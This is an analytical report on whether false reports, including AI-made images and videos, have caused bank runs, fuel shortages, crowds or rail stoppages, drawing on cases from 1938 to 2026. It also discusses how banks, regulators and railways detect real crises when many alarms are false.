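In nearly every case there had been real trouble nearby. Krajbanka had failed in Latvia, Corporate Commercial Bank in Bulgaria and the co-operatives in Sheyang. A credit co-operative had failed near the Bank of Saga a few months before the email. The dry cleaner in Toyokawa had been a victim when a finance company in the next town failed in 1966. People who have recently seen a real failure are probably much more likely to believe a false report about a bank.

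### What ended the runs

Toyokawa Shinkin made things worse at first. On 14 December it put up a notice inviting customers with doubts about its finances to come upstairs. People took this to mean that staff were discussing the bankruptcy on the second floor, and the bank had to take the notice down.

The bank then tried several things at once. Newspapers printed denials at its request. An official of the Bank of Japan, the central bank, told reporters that the bank was sound and that the central bank had sent it extra cash. Staff stacked the notes in front of the main vault in a pile a metre high and five metres wide, visible from the counter. Nagaoka and Takemura credit a joint guarantee of the bank's soundness by the regional finance bureau and the central bank's Nagoya branch with ending the run. Any of these measures could have ended it, or it may have ended because most of the people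 who wanted their money had got it.

Banks in Sheyang piled banknotes above head height behind the glass, and armoured cars kept bringing more. Some branches stayed open 24 hours a day. The county's governor promised that the central bank and the rural banks would protect all depositors, according to Retail Banker International's *Local government steps in to calm bank run in eastern China*. People were still queuing on the third day, so the cash did not calm everyone immediately. A pile of cash is still better evidence that a bank can pay its customers than a denial, which a bank with no money could also issue.

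Silicon Valley Bank's customers were moving millions of dollars online, so piles of cash would not have reassured them. Central bank credit does reassure such customers, provided that the bank has good assets to borrow against. In Bulgaria, the credit line came after Friday's queues but before Monday's, which were shorter, though a weekend to calm down may also have helped.

Arima and his co-authors describe laboratory experiments at Kansai University in which students clicked a button to withdraw and did nothing to stay. Banks failed more often than theory predicted. The researchers suspected that students could hear the others clicking, so they added a second button for staying. After that everybody clicked, and the banks became very stable. Showing how many customers are staying might also make a real bank more stable, though nobody seems to have tested this in a real run.

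### Serbia and the AI agents of late 2026

Serbia's state-owned Banka Poštanska štedionica has faced similar rumours this autumn. On 29 October, a candidate on the students' election list said on public television that there were serious signs of an attempt, stopped by employees, to take about a billion dinars out of the bank. The bank denied any such attempt. But the president of its union said that staff had prevented a "cash payout", according to *Predsednik sindikata banke Poštanska štedionica* (2026). He also said that citizens had no reason for fear.

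*Zašto Nemanja Šarović širi paniku?!* (2026) reports that a week later the bank rejected a claim by another man, Nemanja Šarović, that it was "kaput". The next day, 6 November, people were queuing outside banks and withdrawing savings. The central bank said that the dinar was stable and that Poštanska štedionica was meeting all its obligations, according to *Long queues outside banks; National Bank of Serbia issues urgent statement* (2026). *Redovi ispred banaka, građani podižu štednju* (2026) adds that the central bank was supervising Poštanska štedionica daily.

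The queues may have had little to do with either claim. Mondo, a Serbian news site, reported that day that the dinar had weakened and that people had rushed to buy euros because of a different bank, Alta banka, whose pensioners Poštanska štedionica was arranging to pay. Vajdaság MA's *A Postatakarék Bank cáfolja a stabilitását megkérdőjelező állításokat* (2026) reports that on 22 November Poštanska štedionica complained of new calls on social media to withdraw money and described them as the latest in a series of unsuccessful attempts. The bank was still operating then, so the "kaput" claim had not come true. It is less certain that everything people said about the bank was false, because most of the denials came from the bank and its regulator.

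In the United States, large banks said in October that they were detecting AI agents inside customers' accounts. Many customers had given an agent their password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). There is no public evidence that depositors moved money in response, and the report was true, so the case would fail the first part of the test even if they had. Agents could in principle carry out a run faster than people, but technical hurdles and customers' inertia make this unlikely any time soon, according to Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026).

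### The fuel queues of March 2026

In early 2026 the war between Iran and the United States and Israel effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes. Drivers in many countries had good reason to expect higher prices and some reason to expect shortages.

In India, social media posts said fuel was about to run out. Business Today's *‘No stock’ boards, and rumours* (2026) describes queues in at least six states. In Telangana, dealers said sales had reached 2.5 to 3 times the normal level and some stations had temporarily run out. That sales level is close to the one at which stations ran out in the hypothetical town with half-empty tanks. In Gujarat, stations had eight to ten times as many customers as usual and sold two days' worth of fuel within hours. People in Balaghat queued late at night with bottles and cans, even when their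 tanks were partly full.

The national government repeatedly said there was no shortage, and state officials gave similar assurances. The president of the Telangana dealers' association told The Logical Indian, in *Panic Buying Hits Petrol Pumps in Hyderabad, Ahmedabad and Indore*, that the depots had enough fuel but tankers could not refill the stations as fast as drivers emptied them. Omar Abdullah, the chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, complained that everyone believed the rumours and no one believed the government. He also threatened to shut all the petrol pumps for several days if the crowds did not leave, which gave drivers another reason to fill up.

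This is the best candidate for a self-fulfilling report among the recent cases. If the depots were full, the claim that local stations were about to run out was false when people made it. Drivers acted on it, and many stations ran out of fuel. The fourth part of the test remains uncertain because news of the war might have sent people to fill up even without the rumours.

Thailand had a more obvious supply problem, since it imports 70% to 80% of its oil, about half of it from the Middle East. On 17 March, the broadcaster Thai PBS reported that stations in several provinces had run out and that new deliveries were lasting only two or three hours. In Chai Nat province, a delivery of 6,000 litres, enough for 240 drivers at 25 litres each, attracted long queues, and owners limited how much each person could buy. In Trang province, some stations were dry for a day or two. Thai PBS Verify, in *Image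 of villagers lying on roadside waiting to buy fuel was AI-generated* (2026), attributed the queues to a combination of supply, demand and distribution.

In Bangladesh, the same war led to fears of a shortage. These fears brought larger crowds than usual to filling stations in Dhaka and elsewhere, according to Tabassum in *Viral video showing crowd setting fire to a petrol pump is AI‑generated*.

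### Did AI-made clips start the queues?

For a clip to have caused a queue, it must have appeared first.

| Country | AI-made content | Date posted | What was really happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | A crowd sets fire to a petrol pump | 6 March | Crowds at filling stations around that time |
| Philippines | Newsreaders announce a three-month blackout | 14 March | Officials had announced no such blackout |
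| Thailand | Villagers lie by the road waiting for fuel | 18 March | Queues and dry stations by 17 March |

The Thai picture got more than 22,000 likes. It can't have started the queues that journalists had reported the day before, but it might have made later ones longer. The Bangladeshi video got more than 525,000 views. Tabassum does not say exactly when the crowds there formed, so they could have formed before or after the video appeared. The video showed arson, not a queue, and she found no real fire behind it.

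The fake Philippine newscast said that the country's oil would run out by 15 April and that a three-month nationwide blackout would begin five days later. People shared the posts 68,200 times, according to VERA Files' *Reel on ‘nationwide brownout’ due to fuel shortage AI-GENERATED* (2026). A link that supposedly listed the first areas to lose power led to a product on a shopping site, so the aim was probably to sell things. The claim may have sounded plausible because the president had said on 3 March that the country had enough oil for 50 to 60 days, which would last only until late April without new deliveries. Viewers could hardly have caused such a blackout by filling their tanks, however many did so.

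Real pictures with false captions were just as easy to find. Indians shared old photographs of "No Stock" signs. Full Fact found in *Video shows queue for fuel in Spain, not UK* (2026) that a video of drivers queuing for fuel in Seville on 2 March was shared a week later as footage from Britain, with captions saying the UK could run out of petrol within two days. Britain did have some real queues, but trade bodies said supplies were stable.

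In Australia, people shared a video of supermarket shelves in Darwin as proof that the country had run out of petrol. Reinwald (2026) explained in *Flood-hit supermarket clip used to stoke fear of fuel crisis panic-buying* that floods had cut the road that supplied the shop. Australia had 39 days' worth of petrol at the latest count, and suppliers had cancelled only six oil shipments, compared with the 81 it receives in an average month.

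Seo (2026), in *Lessons from Japan’s SNS-Driven Panic Buying Scare*, writes that a wave of toilet paper buying in Japan began when people shared a photograph of shoppers grabbing rolls during the 1973 oil shock. This was the oldest picture, and it may have had the largest effect. The photograph was genuine, and anyone who recognised it knew that it was more than 50 years old, but it still reminded people of what other shoppers might do.

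### Toilet paper in 1973 and petrol in 2021

The United States had a toilet paper scare soon after Japan's. On 11 December 1973, Harold Froehlich, a congressman from Wisconsin, warned that the country might face a serious shortage within months. He had learned that the federal government was struggling to get enough bids to supply its offices. Eight days later, the television host Johnny Carson joked about the shortage to an audience of millions. Shoppers bought extra rolls, many shops ran out, and Carson later told viewers that there was no shortage.

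The scare seems to pass the second and third parts of the test. The first is doubtful because paper was in tight supply that year and Froehlich had only said that a shortage might come. Carson's joke was a public signal of the sort Morris and Shin describe, so even a viewer who got the joke could sensibly buy an extra pack before the neighbours did.

Britain's fuel queues in September 2021 began after news leaked on the 23rd that BP was closing some petrol stations because of a shortage of lorry drivers. Only about 20 of BP's 1,200 stations were shut for lack of deliveries. Drivers rushed to fill up, and within days the trade body for independent stations said that between 50% and 90% of its members' pumps were dry in some areas. The army began delivering fuel on 4 October. The report turned a small shortage into a large one, but it was not self-fulfilling, because it was true from the start.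 A false report of the same closures could presumably have had the same effect.

### When officials blame rumour

Blaming rumours for a shortage lets a government avoid explaining its own planning. In India, officials' assurances about petrol may well have been right, since some cities gave stock figures. Ujjain's pumps, for example, had about 40,000 litres of diesel and 16,000 litres of petrol before demand surged. It was less clear whether there was enough gas. In Solapur, only one station was selling fuel for gas-powered auto-rickshaws, and the queue stretched for more than a kilometre. The government was also protecting some gas supplies for priority users, which suggests there was not enough for everyone.

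In Bulgaria, people who believed the central bank's reassurances on 17 June 2014 and left their money in Corporate Commercial Bank lost access to it three days later. Officials described the runs on it and a second bank as an organised attack. There probably was a campaign against the banks, but Corporate Commercial Bank also had a huge shortfall in its accounts. An official denial is not enough for an outsider to tell a baseless rumour from a true one. They also need to know whether deliveries have fallen, how much is in the depots or what an independent auditor thinks of the bank's assets.

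### Panic in the newspapers

Stories of mass panic can themselves be false. On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported terror across the country. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people had heard the play and at least one million of them had been frightened. But his team had interviewed only 135 people in depth, most of them chosen because the broadcast had upset them.

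The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that the panic over the 1938 "War of the Worlds" radio broadcast was largely a myth. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to the programme. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make radio look irresponsible. Some listeners were certainly frightened, but there is little evidence that large crowds fled.

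Sociologists who study fires, floods and earthquakes have reached a similar conclusion. Enrico Quarantelli, who spent decades interviewing survivors, found that people seldom panic and usually help each other. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, alarming stories about the Superdome, a New Orleans stadium sheltering thousands of people, led officials to prepare to collect about 200 bodies there, but they found six.

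Cash machines in Latvia and petrol stations in India really did run out, but people can cause a shortage without panicking, as in the hypothetical town with half-empty tanks. One customer queuing at a Riga branch told a reporter he was confident everything was fine at Swedbank, and the bank still held 98.5% of its deposits when the worst of the rush was over. Words like "stampede" are therefore a poor guide to what happened, and so are news photographs, because journalists tend to photograph the longest queue they can find.

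## Case reports of AI-made crowds, explosions and protests

On Halloween night in 2024, thousands of people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin to watch a parade that nobody had organised. They had read about it on the website myspirithalloween.com or in social media posts that repeated its listing. Of the known cases, this is the closest to an AI-made report coming true.

### A parade and a Christmas market

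The listing advertised floats and street performances. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the listing reached people mainly because it ranked well on Google and because TikTok users shared it in good faith. Futurism reported that people waited for at least an hour before police asked them to go home.

The website's owner, Nazir Ali, told Wired that "AI was involved 10 per cent or 20 per cent" and that his staff did the rest, according to The Irish Post (2024). He told the BBC that a writer had mistakenly used details of an earlier year's event. Indicator's writer suspects that a language model listed some real Halloween events and then made up the one in Dublin. An outsider can't tell who is right without the site's drafts, but the listing was partly AI-made on either account.

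Ali denied running a scam and pointed out that he could have sold fake tickets but hadn't. His site earned advertising money from people who read about the parade, whether or not there was one. His conduct looks more like carelessness than deception.

The listing was false and people acted on it, and they would hardly have lined the street without it. But it advertised a parade, and only a crowd came, so strictly the case fails the third part of the four-part test. If the website had reported only that thousands of people would gather on O'Connell Street that night, the report would have passed all four parts.

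The listing gave a time and a place, so everyone who believed it arrived together. People couldn't check it by looking outside, because the parade wasn't due yet. Once the first arrivals had lined the street, others probably took them as evidence that a parade was coming, as in an information cascade.

A year later, AI-made pictures of a Christmas market at Buckingham Palace had a weaker effect. They appeared in September 2025 after Royal Collection Trust, the charity that runs visits to the palace, announced a small seasonal gift shop. The announcement, *The Royal Mews Christmas Shop* (2025), now includes a statement that there will be no Christmas market. Posts about the market spread in several languages, including Thai, Arabic and Armenian.

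The Independent's *Tourists are flocking to Buckingham Palace's 'Christmas market'* suggests a large crowd, but an AFP report carried by CP24 (2025) gives less evidence of one. Of the three people it quoted, one had gone to the palace to see the market, one had realised before her holiday that it was fake, and one learned that from the reporter. The palace draws crowds of tourists anyway, and nobody counted how many had come for the market. Visitors could also come on any day of the season, so even many disappointed visitors would not have formed a crowd like Dublin's.

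### The explosion near the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. The earliest post AFP found came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The New Arab (2023), but the picture's origin was unknown. An account posing as Bloomberg News and the real account of the Russian broadcaster RT shared the picture, NPR (2023) reported. Both had the blue check mark, which Twitter by then sold to anyone. The Indian television network Republic TV reported the explosion based on RT's post and later withdrew the story.

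CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13. The broader S&P 500 went from 0.02% up on the day to 0.15% down, and was positive again by 10:11. AFP put the S&P 500's low at 0.29% below Friday's close. Share prices often move this much in a few minutes, so the timing is the main evidence that the image caused the fall. The Dumas Clarion reported that gold and government bonds rose briefly, as they tend to when investors are frightened.

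The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. By then prices had been back to normal for about 15 minutes. People had already noticed problems with the picture. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates online evidence, pointed out that the fence merged into the crowd barriers and that no witnesses had posted anything. A real explosion beside such a large office building would have produced many other pictures within minutes.

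This false alarm corrected itself because the fall in prices gave traders a reason to buy. Anyone who knew the report was false could profit when shares recovered, and their buying would push prices up. A depositor who knows that a rumour about her bank is false makes no such profit by leaving her money there, so the stock market's quick recovery is little reason to expect a bank to recover as easily.

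### Pictures of unrest

Protests against immigration raids began in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025, and National Guard troops arrived two days later. In one of the best-known AI-made clips, an invented guardsman called Bob talked cheerfully to the camera about his day on duty. The clip could not have started the protests, since they had already brought the real troops there, and it gave viewers no reason to go anywhere. Other fakes might have drawn people to the protests later, but there is no public evidence that any did. Chatbots also wrongly told users that genuine photographs of guardsmen sleeping on floors came from Afghanistan.

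AI-made pictures of British crowds have mostly appeared after the real crowds had gathered. Annie Lab (2025) found that several Indian news outlets illustrated their reports of an anti-immigration rally in London in September 2025 with a picture that was probably AI-made. The picture showed a structure like the Arc de Triomphe, which is in Paris, in the background. On 6 September 2026, hundreds of people protested in Portsmouth after about 140 migrants came ashore. Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) reports that two widely shared pictures of the protest were fake. Pictures that appear after a protest has started can't have caused it, but they may change how large or angry it looks to someone far away.

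A fake picture of Wigan, in north-west England, is a better test because it was shared as showing a crowd that was there "tonight". It showed thousands of people at a rally against the Reform party before a by-election in 2026. Full Fact's *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election* explains that the streets did not match the town centre and that the picture contained an invisible watermark from an AI tool. There is no sign that anyone went to join the crowd. The German climate experiment suggests that some supporters who believed the picture might even have felt less need to go.

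Rioters in Northern Ireland did serious damage in June 2026, when firefighters attended 62 incidents in one evening, according to The Journal. Full Fact's *Footage of 2025 Ballymena fire falsely linked to recent Belfast riots* shows that at least one clip said to be of these riots was real footage of a fire during unrest in Ballymena a year earlier. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of the risks of AI-made images, mentions synthetic pictures shared during a confrontation in Northern Ireland but gives no evidence that they led anyone to take to the streets.

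### Real violence and false pictures in Mexico

In Mexico, people close to the danger saw the fakes and had to decide how to respond. On 22 February 2026, soldiers killed Nemesio Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. His followers blocked roads and burned buses and shops, and more than 70 people died in the violence. *After killing of top drug lord, cartels use fake news* (Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher, 2026) describes false reports that gunmen had taken over Guadalajara's airport, and fake pictures of a plane on fire there and smoke over the resort of Puerto Vallarta. *This isn’t a real image of Puerto Vallarta on fire* (Briceño, 2026) points out that one picture of the resort in flames still had the logo of Google's Gemini chatbot on it.

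The government counted between 200 and 500 inaccurate or troublesome posts, according to an AP report in Newsday (2026). University researchers classified nearly a quarter of them as fabricated or manipulated with AI, which would be at most about 125 posts. Up to 30 of the 200 to 500 posts had more than 100,000 views each.

Passengers at Guadalajara's airport did panic. Reuters verified videos of them stampeding while vehicles burned outside, according to Atlas News' *L004-MEXICO PANICO EN EL AEROPUERTO TRAS MUERTE NARCO* (2026). Reuters' *Tourists recount panic after Mexico cartel violence halts Puerto Vallarta flights* reports that one passenger, Luz Moso, said people had run in shouting that someone was coming to shoot them. The airport's operator said nothing had happened inside and blamed "hysteria among passengers", according to Mexico News Daily's *Airlines suspend some Jalisco flights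 due to security concerns*.

Serendipia's *Violence after the death of El Mencho* (2026) attributes the stampede to fear spread through social media and reports that about 500 automated accounts amplified false claims. This is evidence that the claims spread widely, but it doesn't show that the passengers who ran had seen them. Real smoke outside and a few people shouting could have been enough to start the stampede. It is also unclear whether the picture of the burning plane appeared before the stampede. The report that gunmen had taken over the airport was false.

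False posts may also have kept people safe. Sarai Olguín, a student in Guadalajara, told AP about a post that threatened mass killing from a set time onwards. In her view, such posts had helped keep people off the streets. But governments had also told residents to stay indoors, and the shooting was real, so many people would probably have stayed home without the posts.

### Small false alarms

A prank in Ireland is better evidence that AI-made pictures lead people to act. In October 2025 police complained that people were using AI to make realistic pictures of intruders. The pictures led emergency services to respond to burglaries that were not happening, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025). AI probably mattered more here than in Dublin, because faking a convincing picture of a stranger in a particular house would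 once have taken some skill.

People do not respond to every alarming picture in this way. In August 2026, residents of Wexford and other places saw AI-made images of the Cat in the Hat, a children's book character, menacing their neighbourhoods. Police reassured them that nothing had happened, according to the OECD's *Irish Police Debunk AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Hoax* (2026).

### A collection of British cases

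Well-known cases are likely to be unusual, so it helps to look at a larger collection. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. AI was certainly involved in only 33 of the cases and almost certainly in another 13. The researchers asked whether each claim was substantially false, whether enough people believed it for a particular harm to result, and whether those people could act on it and might want to.

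| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| Nothing important would follow from believing it | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The people who believed it could not act, or had no reason to | 6 |
| Could cause or contribute to harm | 46 |

The 46 cases fall into eight overlapping groups, according to whether they could contribute to:

- unrest or vigilante violence;
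- serious abuse of individuals;
- losses from scams;
- damage to health;
- distrust of the police and courts;
- opposition to climate policy;
- belief in conspiracy theories;
- wider changes in political and social attitudes.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues singled out two cases for their potential to trigger or justify unrest. In February 2025, Elon Musk shared an AI-made picture of masked men with axes at a hospital in Birmingham, which received more than 1.7 million views. The other case, from January 2026, was a set of pictures of "British vigilantes" slashing migrants' boats. The researchers report no violence resulting from either. By "potential" they mean that the conditions for harm were present, and they say proving harm would take further research.

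Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, but more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. For example, people in Dubai knew that an AI-made picture of the Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire was false, and people elsewhere who believed it could do little about it. Fakes of distant emergencies may often cause no harm for this reason. But a false report can reach someone who can act on it, as when an AI-made video about a coup in France led an African head of state to contact President Macron.

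None of the eight groups covers bank runs or shortages, but some fakes showed the prime minister announcing limits on cash withdrawals, which would give anyone who believed them a reason to withdraw money early. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues treat these as attacks on the government and do not report that anyone went to a bank. Full Fact chooses which claims to check, so its cases are not a random sample of AI-made claims.

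### What happened in each case

| Case | False when made? | Did people act on it? | Did the reported event follow? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Yes | Probably, by selling shares | No | Does not apply |
| Dublin parade, 2024 | Yes | Yes, thousands came | A crowd did, but no parade | The crowd almost certainly would not |
| Birmingham hospital, 2025 | Yes | No evidence | No | Does not apply |
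| Los Angeles guardsman, 2025 | Yes | No evidence | Protests had already begun | Yes |
| Intruder prank in Ireland, 2025 | Yes | Yes, emergency services responded | No | Does not apply |
| Buckingham Palace market, 2025 | Yes | Yes, some people visited | No | Does not apply |
| Guadalajara airport, 2026 | Yes | Possibly, by running or staying indoors | No | Does not apply |
| Portsmouth protest, 2026 | The pictures were, but the protest was real | No evidence | The protest came first | Yes |

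AI-made content has clearly caused false alarms, as when a fake picture of a damaged bridge stopped trains. But no one has shown that it caused a bank run, a shortage or a riot in any of these cases, or that the AI-made clips about fuel in early 2026 did.

Some cases may have gone unrecognised. Social media companies restrict researchers' access to data on who saw a post, and private group chats leave almost no public record. Fact-checkers most often identified AI by visible or audible glitches, which they found in 68 of the 112 British cases, so they are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes. Sound recordings are especially hard to identify as AI-made, because a skilled impersonator can produce the same result as a voice generator.

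It can also be impossible to find out who made a fake and why. Researchers suspected the cartel of spreading some of the false posts in Mexico, but officials said other accounts spreading lies had no established criminal links. Even when the maker is known, it may be unclear how much AI contributed. In Dublin, if Ali's staff really did copy an old listing by mistake, the same crowd could have gathered without AI.

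## Detecting a real crisis when some reports are fake

Banks, police forces and railways often have to act on an alarming report before anyone knows whether it is true. Many now monitor social media to learn of trouble sooner, so more false reports reach them too.

### Watching for bank runs

Two months after the run on Silicon Valley Bank, American banks were adding social media monitoring and emergency procedures for rumours that might cause withdrawals, according to Cyprus Mail's *US banks rethink social media as a threat not a marketing tool* (2023). Spezzati's *ECB asks some lenders to monitor social media* (2024) reported that the European Central Bank later asked some banks to watch for a worsening mood online. Mexico's central bank also analyses the text of news and social media, according to Izquierdo's *Social media and liquidity risk management* (2026).

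At least one US bank regulator has hired a company to detect crises from social media posts. *Social media spurred the last banking crisis* (Schwartz, 2024) describes its contract with Inca Digital, whose software originally tracked discussion of cryptocurrencies. The software sorts posts by topic, counts those about the risks of a particular bank and alerts the regulator when the count passes a threshold. In a test on old posts about Silicon Valley Bank, it would have sent an alert at about 4 p.m. on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the day before the mass withdrawals. But the bank began announcing its losses at about the same time, so a regulator who read the announcements would have known just as soon. The live system had produced no alerts by May 2024.

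*Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) is a stricter test because it includes banks that had no run. In 160,000 tweets, the mood worsened significantly before the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the comparison banks did not usually show such strong negative shifts across several emotions at once. But normal fluctuations could set off too many false alarms for the method to work alone, and each bank would need its own threshold.

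It is also unclear whether monitors should track how much attention a bank gets or the tone of the posts about it. The Twitter study by Cookson and colleagues found that attention mattered but tone did not. However, the FSB, an international body of financial regulators, cites a study of Italian banks in which deposits grew more slowly when tweets about a bank were negative, especially if the bank was already in distress. Monitors also can't see most private chats on WhatsApp, Slack or Discord, as the ABA Banking Journal pointed out.

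Central banks can look for signs of a real run in payments between banks. Triepels, Daniels and Heijmans (2018), in *Detection and explanation of anomalous payment behavior in real-time gross settlement systems*, trained a neural network to compress records of these payments and then reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct ordinary days well, so a large error suggests something unusual. The method detected a real bank run "with reasonable accuracy". *Shallow or deep?* tested a similar method in Canada, but used simulated runs because the country had not had a real one in recent memory. Neither result shows how often such an alarm would be right in daily use.

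### Watching for unrest and shortages

Protest forecasters have published more useful figures. EMBERS, a system funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, used tweets, news and blogs to predict protests in ten Latin American countries. Its developers reported in 2014 that it had caught roughly four-fifths of the protests in its test and that roughly two-thirds of its warnings had come true, with about a week's notice. Protests are common in those countries and organisers often announce them in advance, so they are much easier to predict than bank runs.

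Humanitarian forecasters mostly use slower information. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths from armed conflict month by month, mainly from records of past violence and a country's general conditions. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network tracks rainfall, harvests and food prices. One fake video would hardly change either forecast, but neither could warn a town about a riot or a petrol queue that evening.

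Police need that sort of warning. In 2025 the British government said it was setting up a national team to help police forces monitor signs of unrest online. No figures on the team's accuracy seem to be public.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose a bank run begins on one bank-day in 50,000, where a bank-day is one bank on one day, and a social media monitor catches 95% of runs but wrongly sounds the alarm on 1% of quiet bank-days. Five million bank-days would include 100 runs. The monitor would catch 95 of them but also raise 49,999 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

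These figures are invented, and the rate of runs is unrealistically high. In a country with 5,000 banks, it would mean a new run about every ten working days. The monitor would also raise about 50 false alarms every day, and the staff who had to investigate them would probably soon stop taking them seriously.

An independent check helps a great deal. Suppose the supervisor also looks at withdrawals, using a test that catches 90% of runs and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and acts only if both tests indicate a run. A third check, perhaps phone calls to the bank's largest customers, might be as good as the second.

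| Alarms required | Runs caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 95 | 49,999 | 0.2% |
| Social media and withdrawals | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Those two and a third check | 77 | 5 | 94% |

Requiring more alarms means missing more runs and takes time. The FSB collected details of about 80 runs and found that the median bank in the runs of 2022 and 2023 lost 7% of its deposits a day, compared with 1% in earlier runs. Withdrawal data can't warn of a run before the withdrawals begin, but they can identify one whether or not the rumour behind it is true. If a fake video leads thousands of customers to take out their money, the bank has a real run and the alarm is correct.

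The same alarm deserves more attention during a panic. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) looked for banks whose payments in March 2023 were more than five standard deviations below normal. They found 22 runs among about 635 banks in four working days, or one for every 115 bank-days. At that rate, about 45% of the hypothetical social media monitor's alarms would be right. But during a panic, people also talk about banks that aren't facing runs. If the monitor wrongly sounded the alarm on 10% of quiet bank-days instead of 1%, only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

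Knowing which banks are vulnerable also helps. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) found that about 82% of the banks that had runs were listed on the stock market, compared with 37% of the others. That means roughly 7% of listed banks and 1% of unlisted ones had runs. Banks with and without runs still had a lot in common, and differences in their accounts could not explain every run. Only two of the banks that had runs failed during the episode, so even detecting every run correctly would have been a poor way to predict failures.

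### One fake in many feeds

Adding more social media feeds would not give a supervisor the same improvement unless the feeds made their mistakes independently. If two independent feeds each caught 95% of runs and gave false alarms on 1% of quiet days, an alarm from both would be right about 15% of the time. If the same fakes fooled both feeds, the second would sound the alarm whenever the first did, and the chance of a real run would stay at 0.2%. Even if the second feed repeated only half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be less than 0.4%.

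News reports may not be independent of social media either. Republic TV's report of an explosion near the Pentagon, for example, relied on RT's post. In September 2026, *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described viral videos with alarming storm warnings for various US states. A program that counted such videos would have found wide apparent agreement about storms that forecasters had not predicted.

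The FSB notes that repetition can make a message more believable, so people who read the posts themselves can also be misled. An analyst should therefore ask where each report came from before counting it. One call from a branch manager who can see the street may be better evidence than a thousand posts that trace back to one video.

### The bridge in Lancaster

A small earthquake shook north-west England at 11.23 p.m. on 3 December 2025. It had a magnitude of 3.3 and began just off the coast at Silverdale, according to *‘Powerful’ late-night 3.3-magnitude earthquake rocks northwest England* (Coates, 2025). People felt it across Lancashire and the southern Lake District, but police had no reports of damage or injuries.

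A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the main railway line through Lancaster. In the picture, part of the wall appeared to have collapsed, and there was rubble on the ground. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found no damage, and the line had fully reopened by about 2 a.m. (Abo Marq, 2025, *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*).

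According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, the stop delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. Few passengers noticed, because most trains at that hour carry freight or sleeping travellers. A railway expert told the BBC that sleeper trains run slowly on purpose and can make up lost time.

A BBC reporter visited the bridge and found it intact. The BBC also put the picture through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI. Naomi Owusu, who runs a live-publishing company, later pointed out that the light was too intense, the fallen stones looked too fresh and a metal fence was missing, but she said none of these details alone proved the picture was fake. Nobody has established who made the picture, and the transport police did not investigate. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) describes it only as suspected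 to be AI-generated.

Five days after the earthquake, a member of Parliament or the Lords asked the government how it would prevent AI-made pictures from stopping trains. In *Railways*, Hendy (2025) replied for the government on 22 December that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its staff slow or stop trains and send someone to inspect. Meanwhile, they check drivers' reports, closed-circuit cameras and sensors on the structure. Hendy wrote that AI and reports from the public can be useful but "do not replace evidence".

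The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to sort news stories, classified most reports of the rail disruption as describing an AI incident. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* shows that it filed the BBC's report as "complementary information", apparently because the article mentioned the chatbot that had helped expose the fake. Incident counts from automated news monitoring can therefore depend on how a journalist tells the story.

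### The cost of stopping and the cost of carrying on

Network Rail was probably right to stop the trains. There had just been an earthquake, it was dark, and many people could have died if a train had crossed a broken bridge. A month earlier, a train had derailed at Shap, further north on the same line, after a suspected landslip. Nobody was hurt, but the accident closed the railway between Preston and Carlisle for at least all of the next day, according to Network Rail's *Update on disruption for passengers after Shap train derailment*.

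Suppose that stopping the trains and inspecting a bridge costs £100,000, while letting a train run onto a broken bridge costs £100 million in deaths, injuries and repairs. Stopping is worthwhile if the report has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being true, so even a report that is almost certainly false can justify a stop.

If fakes became so common that fewer than one report in 1,000 was true, a railway following the same rule would ignore them all, including the true ones. Cheaper checks are a better answer. If looking through a camera costs £100, it is worth doing even when only one report in a million is true, and the railway can keep full stops for bridges it cannot see.

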